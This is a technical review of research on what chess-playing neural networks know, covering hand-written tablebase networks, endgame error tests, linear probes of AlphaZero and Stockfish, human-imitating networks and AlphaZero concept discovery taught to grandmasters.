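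A network that plays without search can in principle carry out a long procedure, even though it performs a fixed number of steps on each position. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) asked language models to write every weight of a game-playing network themselves, with no training data. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 built one network for king and rook against king and another for king and queen against king. With White to move, the first forces mate from all 175,168 legal positions in at most sixteen moves, and the second from all 144,508 in at most ten.

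They do it by storing the solution. The input has a number for each piece on each square, 1 if the piece is there and 0 if not. To detect a single position, a unit can compute

max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2),

where the three inputs are 1 when the White king, the White rook and the Black king stand on the chosen squares. The unit outputs 1 if all three are there and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each position, each connected to a good move worked out beforehand, the network is a tablebase in another form. It plays a sixteen-move mate by looking up one move at a time, and nothing in it represents the moves to come.

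Opus also built versions from heuristics, such as confining the enemy king and bringing White's own king closer. These networks forced mate against every possible defence from only 8.66% of the king-and-rook positions and 29.16% of the king-and-queen positions. They won 61.79% of the time with the rook and 54.41% with the queen against one opponent, so games against a single defender can make a technique look much better than it is.

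Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the main networks in the study. The king-and-queen network always chose a legal move and always gave mate in one when it could. In all 144,508 positions, it never allowed an avoidable stalemate or left its queen where Black could take it. However, it won only 9.13% of 3,000 games against an opponent choosing the most awkward replies. In the rest, it made safe moves until it reached the move limit. The king-and-rook network won 0.57% and usually lost its rook. The queen network encoded accurate structural knowledge of checks, stalemates and undefended pieces, but could not combine it into a procedure.

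Counting blunders does not detect a failure to make progress, as in the earlier example of a queen that moves back and forth forever. With a queen against a lone king, White can spoil the win only by losing the queen or giving stalemate. Garrido Merchán's network avoids both but can rarely give mate. By Haque's definition it makes no mistakes, the same result as her strong version of Leela. Haque leaves the study of moves that keep a win but lengthen it to future work.

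Garrido Merchán argues that a fixed network cannot carry out the search needed to join many local decisions into a plan. His own tablebase networks limit that argument, since they mate perfectly without any search. He accepts that the limit is on what a compact set of hand-written rules achieved, not on what the network could represent. Other compact rules might do better. His results also don't show what a network would learn from training, which could be something like a lookup table, an effective procedure, or a large collection of partial rules that no one would think to write by hand.

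### Strengths and gaps side by side

An engine with a general method should succeed wherever that method applies. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) looked for failures in positions that depend on parity (whether a number is odd or even). They built a chess position that works like Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps. On one side of the board, whoever moves first loses. On the other, each player has a few spare pawn moves, so the first player to run out of them loses.

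White wins by pushing a pawn from c3 to c4. Leela's policy gave 20.7% to that move and 50.4% to a losing pawn push from a2 to a4. But its value output gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the correct move and 18.4% after the wrong one. The search found the correct move within a few steps.

Zhou and Riis connect this with the known difficulty neural networks have with parity. Changing any single item changes the parity of the whole, so a partial view of the position gives no clue to the answer. They also say that Leela generally struggles to evaluate zugzwang and similar endgame themes. Their chess evidence consists of a few chosen positions, and Haque's results count against the broader claim. The opposition also depends on parity, because it depends on whether the number of squares between the kings is odd or even. Yet Haque found that a network from the same training run as theirs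 made only five mistakes in the king-and-pawn ending. Leela may handle parity well when the numbers are small and the positions common, but less well when spare moves have to be counted across the whole board.

Search does not always make up for a weakness in the network. In a game between Stockfish and Leela, White had a forced mate in five, starting with a move to c2. Leela's policy ranked a check on a5 first and the correct move second, with 16.5%. The search had still not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Because the policy had ranked the correct first move so high, the difficulty was probably with later moves in the sequence.

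Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, devised a way to find errors without a tablebase. If two positions must have the same result, an engine that evaluates them very differently is wrong about at least one. For example, rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling does not change its result. They generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela evaluate each with a 400-step search, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They also used 400,000 positions from recorded games to compare evaluations before and after Leela's recommended move, before and after a forced move, and after exchanging the two sides' positions.

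| Change that should make no difference | Evaluations over 0.25 apart | Over 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large disagreements are rare, but a few are extreme. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, after which its estimate fell to zero. Increasing the search eightfold reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

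The failures under rotation suggest that some of Leela's knowledge is tied to particular squares, since a method based on the pieces' relative positions would work equally well in any orientation. However, Fluri and colleagues used random arrangements that seldom occur in real games, so the failures may reflect unfamiliar positions more than how Leela handles ordinary endings. Passing the test would also prove little, since an engine can make the same mistake in every orientation.

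Networks can also succeed where a much deeper search fails. A fortress is an arrangement that lets the side with less material hold a draw because the opponent cannot break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built one against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish estimated its own advantage at 7 points. Its estimate stayed above 3 points, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than a hundred moves, but the game ended in a draw. In a position from that game, the paper's largest transformer assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only drawing move and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%.

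Recognising a fortress involves both structural and procedural knowledge. The arrangement of pieces is structural, but it matters because the attacker cannot break through in any number of moves. This is one game chosen by the network's developers, and nobody has yet shown how often such networks miss real fortresses or wrongly identify other positions as fortresses.

Monroe and Chalmers also made a small change to another position. Black could trap a White rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4, and the transformer gave this move 37%. When they removed the White pawn on b2, so that the trap no longer worked, the figure fell to 4.76%. The network's choice evidently depends on something connected with the trap. This comparison is better evidence than a single correct answer, though removing a pawn also changes the material balance and the other moves available.

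### From moves back to knowledge

Search still influences the network's moves when it is switched off, because self-play training adjusted the policy to match the move probabilities that the search produced. When the raw policy finds the right move, it may be reproducing the outcome of many earlier searches in similar positions. This could still be procedural knowledge, since people also turn calculation into habit, but the move alone does not show what the network learned from those searches.

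Haworth and Velliste's network classified 20,592 edge-pawn positions correctly with only 1,233 weights, so it cannot have set aside a separate unit for each position, as Garrido Merchán's tablebase networks do. It must have used regularities, some of them supplied in its inputs, but these could still be a collection of local patterns with no single rule behind them. For Leela, it would help to test positions that were absent from training and unlike anything in it. Haque's proposal to count how often each type of position occurred in the self-play games would be a first step.

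How much an engine's tablebase mistakes matter also depends on which positions it ought to handle. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can steer games towards positions it knows. Tablebase tests measure expert skill, although self-play rewards the skill of a champion. Some of Leela's mistakes may therefore be in positions that its own games would almost never reach, and these would be little evidence of how well it plays the endings it does reach.

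A run of good moves is no easier to interpret. In a famous game against Jan Timman, Nigel Short walked his king from h2 to g5, with the heavy pieces still on the board, to help deliver mate. Monroe and Chalmers report that their transformer chooses the right move at each of White's turns, and suggest that its understanding extends to long-term planning. But each turn is a separate test, and the model could pass them all just by recognising a promising king move each time.

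Mistakes can also understate what a network has learned. In one of Haque's positions, each side has only a king and a queen, and Black can win by giving check on g1. The raw policy gave that move a probability of 9.7%, but gave 10.7% to a check on a1, which draws. The network's value output was 0.35 after the winning check and 0.01 after the other, so the search chose correctly after only a few simulations. A count of raw-policy mistakes would include this position, even though the network held the information needed to choose the right move. Researchers have also found correct solutions in a network's internal layers that it did not go on to play, so a record of its moves would not have revealed them.

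## Reading chess concepts from a network's activations

Probes can find information in a network's activations that never shows in its moves. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero's activations to predict the 93 Stockfish 8 labels and 116 concepts they programmed themselves. Most later probing studies of chess networks adapt their method.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose the concept is whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen. A researcher runs many positions through the network and records the activations **z** of one layer, which for AlphaZero means 16,384 numbers per position. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

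*g*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*,

where **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. This form suits concepts that take a range of values, such as a mobility score. For a yes-or-no concept like the queen capture, the probe passes the total through the function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

McGrath and colleagues trained each probe by choosing the weights that minimise

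(1/*N*) Σ (*g*(**z**ₙ) − *c*ₙ)² + λ (Σ |*w*ᵢ| + |*b*|),

where *N* is the number of training positions and *c*ₙ is the label of position *n*. The first part is the average squared error. The second is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as an L1 penalty. It drives most weights to exactly zero, so the finished probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. Without some such limit, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents in its training data, which held at most 100,000 positions. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. McGrath and colleagues tried two or three values for each probe, between 0.003 and 0.1, and kept whichever worked best on separate positions.

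They then scored the probe on positions it had not met in training. For concepts with a range of values, the score is

*r*² = 1 − Σ (*c*ₙ − *g*(**z**ₙ))² / Σ (*c*ₙ − *c̄*)²,

where *c̄* is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions had the concept, and the score is twice the accuracy minus one. Guessing therefore scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. Most later studies report plain accuracy, so their figures look higher.

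The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the positions of the pieces. Its success would then be weak evidence that the network computes the concept.

### What the network adds to its input

The opposition, from the king-and-pawn ending, illustrates what a linear probe can and cannot do by itself. Imagine a probe that reads the board directly, with one input for each piece on each square, and consider only the kings. The probe has a weight *A* for the White king's square and a weight *B* for the Black king's square, and it answers "yes" when their sum exceeds some threshold *t*. Kings on e5 and e7 are in opposition, and so are kings on d5 and d7, which requires

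*A*(e5) + *B*(e7) > *t* and *A*(d5) + *B*(d7) > *t*.

Kings on e5 and d7 are not in opposition, and neither are kings on d5 and e7, which requires

*A*(e5) + *B*(d7) ≤ *t* and *A*(d5) + *B*(e7) ≤ *t*.

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four weights must total more than 2*t*, but adding the other two shows that the same weights must total at most 2*t*. No weights can satisfy both, so a linear probe cannot detect the opposition from the raw board. If a linear probe succeeds at an inner layer, that layer's activations must already combine the positions of the two kings.

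McGrath and colleagues made this comparison by also training every probe on the network's input. No layer can contain information about the position that the input lacked, but a layer can put the information into a form that a simple formula can use. They compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. Many concepts were easier to predict from inner layers than from the input, so the network had done some of the computation needed to predict them.

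As another control, they trained probes to predict a random number assigned to each position. A probe that predicted these numbers well would only be good at telling arbitrary positions apart. Neither control fully isolates what the network learned, because even an untrained network spreads its input over more numbers, which can accidentally make a concept easier to read. A fair comparison between concepts therefore also needs an untrained network as a baseline.

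### What AlphaZero learned, and when

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, and repeated this for copies of the network saved at intervals during a million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores on a grid of network depth against training time. The positions came from recorded human games and stayed the same throughout, so any change in a score reflects a change in the network. A second training run gave very similar grids.

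Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, was hard to predict early in training. Its *r*² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onward, probes at the tenth layer and beyond scored above 0.75. The *r*² for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. AlphaZero's opening play also changed between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, from treating all first moves alike to strongly preferring the standard ones.

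Scores for checks and queen captures rose over the early layers, partly because each of the network's operations combines information only from neighbouring squares. A bishop's attack from the far side of the board therefore takes several layers to register. The score for mate threats kept rising throughout the network. A mate threat exists when the opponent could give mate immediately if it were their turn. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead, but a probe cannot rule out the possibility that the network recognises common mating patterns instead.

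In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. Imbalance compares each side's types of pieces, for example rewarding a pair of bishops over a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses these quantities to compute something else and then discards them, or keeps them in a form a linear probe cannot read. In both cases, someone who examined only the last layer would have missed them.

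### Why pawn concepts score badly

Some concepts scored poorly everywhere, and a disproportionate number of them involve pawns. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's only bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty is partly responsible. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe for a pawn concept may need weights for many squares, which the penalty discourages.

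The results for material show how strong this effect can be. A simple count gives 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Each player's total was easy to predict from any layer, including the input, and at any stage of training. The difference between the two totals became predictable only after training, even though it is one total minus the other.

A rough calculation explains this. To compute one player's total exactly from the board, a probe needs a weight of 1 for a pawn on each of 48 squares, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 for the other pieces on each of 64 squares. These weights add up to 1,328, so at λ = 0.003 the penalty is about 4. Always guessing the average would produce a much larger squared error, because a player's material can fall from 39 to almost nothing during a game. The probe therefore does better to use the weights. For the difference,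 the weights add up to 2,656 and the penalty is about 8. But the two sides usually have nearly equal material. If the difference is typically about two pawns, guessing the average gives a squared error of only about 4, and the probe does better to leave most weights at zero. The probe's later success means that the trained network had gathered the difference into a few activations, which the probe could read with only a small penalty.

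A sparse probe can also score poorly on a concept that the network computes perfectly. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with one activation per square, where the activation for the enemy queen's square is positive whenever the queen can be captured. A sparse probe might put weight only on the squares where queens are captured most often, and miss the rest. A low score for a pawn concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. This matters especially in endings, where so much of what players need to recognise concerns pawns.

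### When the network and the label disagree

A probe can also score badly because the network evaluates something differently from the person or program that produced the label. To look for signs of this, McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest 0.05% of errors from their probe for Stockfish's total score at the tenth layer of the fully trained network. The probe's score was more favorable to White than Stockfish's in 12 of these positions, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish relies on its search to handle such captures, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for more of them itself, and the probe's scores evidently reflected this difference. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that they tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

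Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the network that replaced Stockfish's hand-written formula. They used 100,000 positions and Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both the network and the formula. Their probes penalized the squares of the weights, which makes weights smaller without forcing most of them to zero. They compared only the network's input and its first hidden layer, because the network then splits into eight branches and uses one depending on how many pieces are left.

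Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the input, but by very different amounts. The score for space hardly changed, while the score for "winnable" was more than four times higher. The "winnable" term reduces the evaluation in endings that are known to be hard to win, such as queen against rook, or endings where each side has one bishop and the bishops move on opposite colours. Pálsson and Björnsson also found that "winnable" and passed pawns were easier to predict in positions with fewer pieces.

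King safety generally agreed poorly with the network. Pálsson and Björnsson also estimated how much each hand-written term helped to explain the two evaluations, and king safety contributed 0.086 for the old formula but only 0.019 for the network. In positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, the old formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. They conclude that the network has its own, better way of assessing king safety. If so, the probe's low score mostly measures the gap between two definitions of the concept. Their conclusion rests on selected positions that they interpreted themselves, and a definition that fits the network better would make the case much stronger.

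They also noticed that the network's evaluation reflected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, even when the threat would take several moves to carry out. The old formula needed a search to find such threats. Stockfish's network has no policy output, so a network can learn to evaluate these threats without learning to choose moves.

### Readable concepts and important ones

A high probe score shows that information is available, but the network may make little use of it. McGrath and colleagues approached this question from the other direction by using concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output. Their formula was

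*v̂* = tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*),

where **c** is a list of concept scores and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With piece counts alone, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn (a rook worth about five pawns, and so on) after 128,000 steps. With Stockfish's broader terms, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 and later.

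Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached a similar view from the games. Before seeing these results, he looked at 100 games from each of several matches between successive versions of AlphaZero. In his opinion, the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood material better, and the version from 64,000 steps understood king safety better. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he saw less improvement in endgame play than in attack and defence. His view agrees with the weights, which is encouraging, but the formula measures only correlation. Material could predict the value output well because players with more material tend to have other advantages.

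Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested the importance of concepts more directly. For each concept, they removed every training position that contained it, such as those where only one player had a pair of bishops, and retrained Stockfish's network on the rest. Each altered version played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. They used the loss in rating to measure the concept's importance and compared it with how well a probe could predict the concept from the normal network's activations.

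| Feature removed from training | Loss in Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The feature about five dark-square pawns was meant to be useless, and the rating loss from removing its positions is within the margin of error. Probes for the bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally accurate, yet removing the bishop-pair positions lowered the engine's rating twice as much. The correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the concept's importance was 0.69, but with only six concepts this is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.96. The correlation rose to 0.92 with a small neural network as the probe and the drop in its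 accuracy after retraining as the measure. Removing positions also removes whatever else the network could have learned from them, so the loss in rating may overstate the concept's importance.

An experiment in the same paper helps interpret probe scores that fall with depth. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. They probed for whether White had a queen and whether it was on its starting square. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate, while probes on the rebuilt position stayed at 100% or improved. The rebuilt position can contain only what passed through the 32 numbers, so those numbers must still have held the information in a form the linear probe could not detect. Information about threats and material might have survived in the same way in AlphaZero's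 later layers, where the probe scores for those terms fell.

### Networks that imitate people

Networks trained to predict human moves can be set to imitate stronger or weaker players, so researchers can compare how readable concepts are at different skill levels. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that human concepts can be read from such networks' activations, and that many become easier to read as the imitated player gets stronger. Simple concepts were easiest to read at early layers, and complex ones emerged in later layers.

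The more recent *Playing Dumb* found almost no effect of skill. It used Maia-2, a single network that receives the position and the players' ratings, grouped into 11 levels from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest level but finds the engine's best move at higher ones. On test positions of this kind, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time when imitating players rated below 1200, and 89.4% of the time when imitating players rated 1800 to 1999.

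They then trained probes for their 172 concepts at every level, using the same positions. Average accuracy was about 96% after each of the network's two transformer blocks. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across levels. Probes trained at one level also worked at the others, with modest losses in accuracy. The network therefore seems to represent much the same facts about the board whether or not it then blunders. In 93.6% of the positions, its weaker choice failed to deal with at least one of the concepts, such as a threat to a piece.

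The design of Maia-2 makes part of this result unsurprising. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a residual network that first turns the position into features, and an attention mechanism that then brings in the players' skill by adding to those features rather than replacing them. A probe may therefore be reading information that the network computed before the ratings could affect it. Probing the features before the attention mechanism would show how much of the 96% was already there. The average also depends heavily on one kind of concept, since 128 of the 172 concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders.

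These differences may explain why the two studies disagree. Counting attackers and defenders is easy, and a network might do it equally well at every skill level. Concepts that need more judgement, such as an overall evaluation, could become clearer as the imitated player improves. The choice of positions could also matter, because *Playing Dumb* kept only those where the network's move changes with skill.

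### An unfamiliar starting position

If a network has learned a concept in a general form, the concept should still be readable in unusual positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Chess960, a version of chess in which the back-rank pieces start in random order. The rules are otherwise almost the same, but memorised openings are useless. The paper studied the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess.

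For standard chess, they used positions covering six strategic themes from a published suite of 1,500 that experts had labelled by theme. For Chess960, they collected 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each theme, annotated by players rated above 2200. They recorded activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer transformer. The table gives the accuracy of two linear probes trained on standard chess and tested on both standard and Chess960 positions.

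| Theme | Sparse probe, standard | Sparse probe, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
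| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Accuracy fell for every theme. Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10–20% and conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns more than on abstract understanding. Their own figures show smaller losses, between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points. With 240 test positions, sampling error can easily shift an accuracy near 70% by three points, so the smallest losses may not be real. The decline may also come from the probe, which learned from standard positions and may have relied on features that go with a theme there but not in Chess960, even if the network represents the theme equally well in both. Different experts labelled the two sets, which could have lowered the scores further.

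When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on Chess960 positions alone, accuracy was often even lower. They suggest that these positions are harder for the transformer to parse. A simpler explanation is that 240 positions are very few for a probe with about a thousand inputs. A shortage of data would also explain why their most flexible probe, a small neural network, did worst, usually scoring between 50% and 70%. Pálsson and Björnsson found neural probes the most informative, but they trained theirs on a million positions.

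For standard chess, accuracy was highest at layers 2 and 5, where it reached 80–85% for the clearest themes. By layer 15 it had dropped to 50–65% for most of them. Lomasov and colleagues take this to mean that the early layers represent chess as people do, while later ones move towards "alien" representations. But a linear probe can fail to detect information that is still present, as the experiment with 32 numbers showed. The decline also does not occur in every network. AlphaZero's score for mate threats rose with depth, and complex concepts emerged late in the networks that imitate people.

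Results from the early layers are also hard to interpret because this transformer receives a candidate move along with the position, and the researchers recorded its activations for the move it preferred. A probe for "advancing the f, g or h pawns" might therefore succeed just by detecting that the input move pushes one of those pawns, which would be easiest in the layers closest to the input. Training the same probes on the input, as McGrath and colleagues did, would show whether this happened.

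Lomasov and colleagues also conclude that such models lack compositional understanding, the ability to apply known principles in new combinations. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about another searchless transformer, trained with guidance from Stockfish 17. The evidence from Chess960 is too limited to settle the question.

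### Recognising an ending and playing it

Each label in the Chess960 study applies to a single position and records only that a theme fits it. This is true even of the several themes that sound procedural, such as "advancing the a, b or c pawns", which describes an action rather than an arrangement like "knight outposts". The pawn label does not specify which pawn to advance first, what to do if the opponent blocks it, or when to stop.

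Stockfish's "winnable" term has the same limit in endings. A probe that recovers it shows that the network distinguishes endings like queen against rook from ones that are easier to win. A player who knows this can sensibly avoid trading into such an ending, but may still not know how to win it. The side with the queen has to force the enemy king towards the edge and separate it from its rook, against many possible defences.

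A more detailed label, such as the distance to mate, would help only partly. This distance is also a function of one position, and a player who always knew it exactly could win by choosing the move that led to the shortest distance. A probe that recovered it accurately would show that the network holds enough information for perfect play, but not that the network compares the positions its moves lead to, or that the distance affects its choice.

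This limit applies however good the probe is. A probe's score at a given layer depends on the activations there and on the labels, so changes to later layers do not affect it. If a network played the king-and-pawn ending perfectly, scrambling every layer after the tenth would make it play terribly, but would not change the accuracy of a tenth-layer probe for the opposition. The score therefore cannot measure the ability to play the ending, even if the information the probe detects is essential to that ability.

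*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a way to bring moves back in while still using concepts of this kind. Its method obtains a probability for each move from each layer of Leela's network and calculates how those moves would change a Stockfish concept on average:

Σₐ *p*ₗ(*a*) [*c*(*s*ₐ) − *c*(*s*)],

where *p*ₗ(*a*) is the probability that layer *l* gives to move *a*, *s* is the current position and *s*ₐ is the position after the move. A positive result for king safety means that the layer favours moves that improve it. This measures a preference and not just the presence of information, but it covers only one move. A good technique may require a move that makes a concept worse for the moment, such as stepping back with the king so that the opponent has to give way.

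*Playing Dumb* states that its concepts do not measure planning over several moves. It says that extending the work to planning would require labels that depend on how play might continue, and a way to validate those labels.

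## Concepts drawn from sequences of moves

Most probes predict labels that describe one position at a time. Concepts can also be defined from a tree search, which records the line of play an engine selects and the lines it explores and rejects. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used these records to look for chess ideas that people do not yet have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier and longer account of the same work.

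A concept is static if it can be found in a single state and dynamic if it is found in a sequence of states. For a car, being on the highway is static and accelerating is dynamic. Structural concepts are static in this sense. Dynamic concepts are the closest existing work comes to procedural ones, but the term is broader because the positions in a sequence can have something in common without forming a technique. ChessQA uses "dynamic" differently, for motifs that appear only after a move.

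### Separating preferred lines from rejected ones

The method for finding a dynamic concept has four steps:

1. Run AlphaZero's search from a position and take the line it prefers, to a depth of 5 or 10 half-moves.
2. Take a line from the same search that AlphaZero rejected. The search must have valued it at least 0.20 lower, visited it at least 10% less, or both, which excludes cases where the choice was arbitrary.
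3. Put every position from both lines through the network and record the activations at one layer.
4. Find the vector **v** that has the smallest total absolute weight and scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every depth.

In symbols, the last step is to

minimise Σ |*v*ᵢ| such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every depth *t* ≤ *T*,

where **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations *t* half-moves into the preferred and rejected lines. If the preferred line works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also add rejected lines that branch off at later moves, so that fewer vectors fit by accident. As printed, the problem has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. A working version must rule this out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the scores.

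Schut and colleagues first tested the optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled. For static concepts, the optimisation compares positions with and without the concept. At the last layer of AlphaZero's main body, the inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a type of piece, and for 76% when it was one of Stockfish's evaluation terms. A random vector would satisfy the inequality about half the time. For strategic themes such as knight outposts, they used preferred and rejected lines from the search, and the inequality held 92% of the time.

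### Filtering the candidates

The search for new concepts used the 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's own games where the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. This selection favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late. Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or matched something people already knew, so two filters were then used to remove such vectors.

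The first stage tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues found "prototypes", other positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's policy on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

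Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on the random positions, so the prototypes may be better training material in general, as well as examples of a particular idea.

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues put 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games through the network. At the last layer of the main body, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter measures what occurs in games,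 which is only a rough guide to what people know, since a grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, which varied between players. They spent two hours solving the first set of puzzles, an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and two hours on a new set. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's comments did not show faulty reasoning.

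| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens the Black king's shelter. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stands better, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not immediately clear what the two examples have in common. The player who studied this concept went from solving none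 of four puzzles to solving two of four.

They tried to clarify such concepts by linking them in a graph to concepts people had labelled. The graph linked this concept to space and recapturing. But according to the 2023 version, the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept does little to identify a new one.

Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because even the most uniform changes consistent with their counts would give about 0.32. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

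The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After an hour with AlphaZero's analysis, players might simply be more willing to consider quiet or counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. A control group could have spent an hour studying AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. Without one, the results suggest that strong players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often, but not that they learned these particular concepts.

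Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good play. In one position, AlphaZero pushed a pawn to force a draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw without risk and gave the opponent chances to make mistakes. Schut and colleagues removed positions with solutions known from theory, such as those in tablebases, so their study has little bearing on textbook endgame technique, the clearest example of procedural knowledge in chess.

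### Does the vector represent a plan?

A vector can satisfy the inequalities that separate preferred lines from rejected ones without representing the plan behind the preferred line. In the winning version of the king-and-pawn ending, White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's move. In the preferred line, White's king steps to e6 and goes on to the seventh rank. In a rejected line, it steps sideways to d5 and Black's king holds it back. A vector that measured only how far forward White's king stands would separate these lines at every depth, although this is a structural concept and contains no information about what to do next.

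The inequalities also do not depend on the order of the moves. Each one compares the two lines at the same depth, and none compares a position with the one before it. Shuffling the depths in the same way for both lines would produce the same set of inequalities and the same vector. The formula therefore does not test for change from one moment to the next, which is what defines a concept like acceleration.

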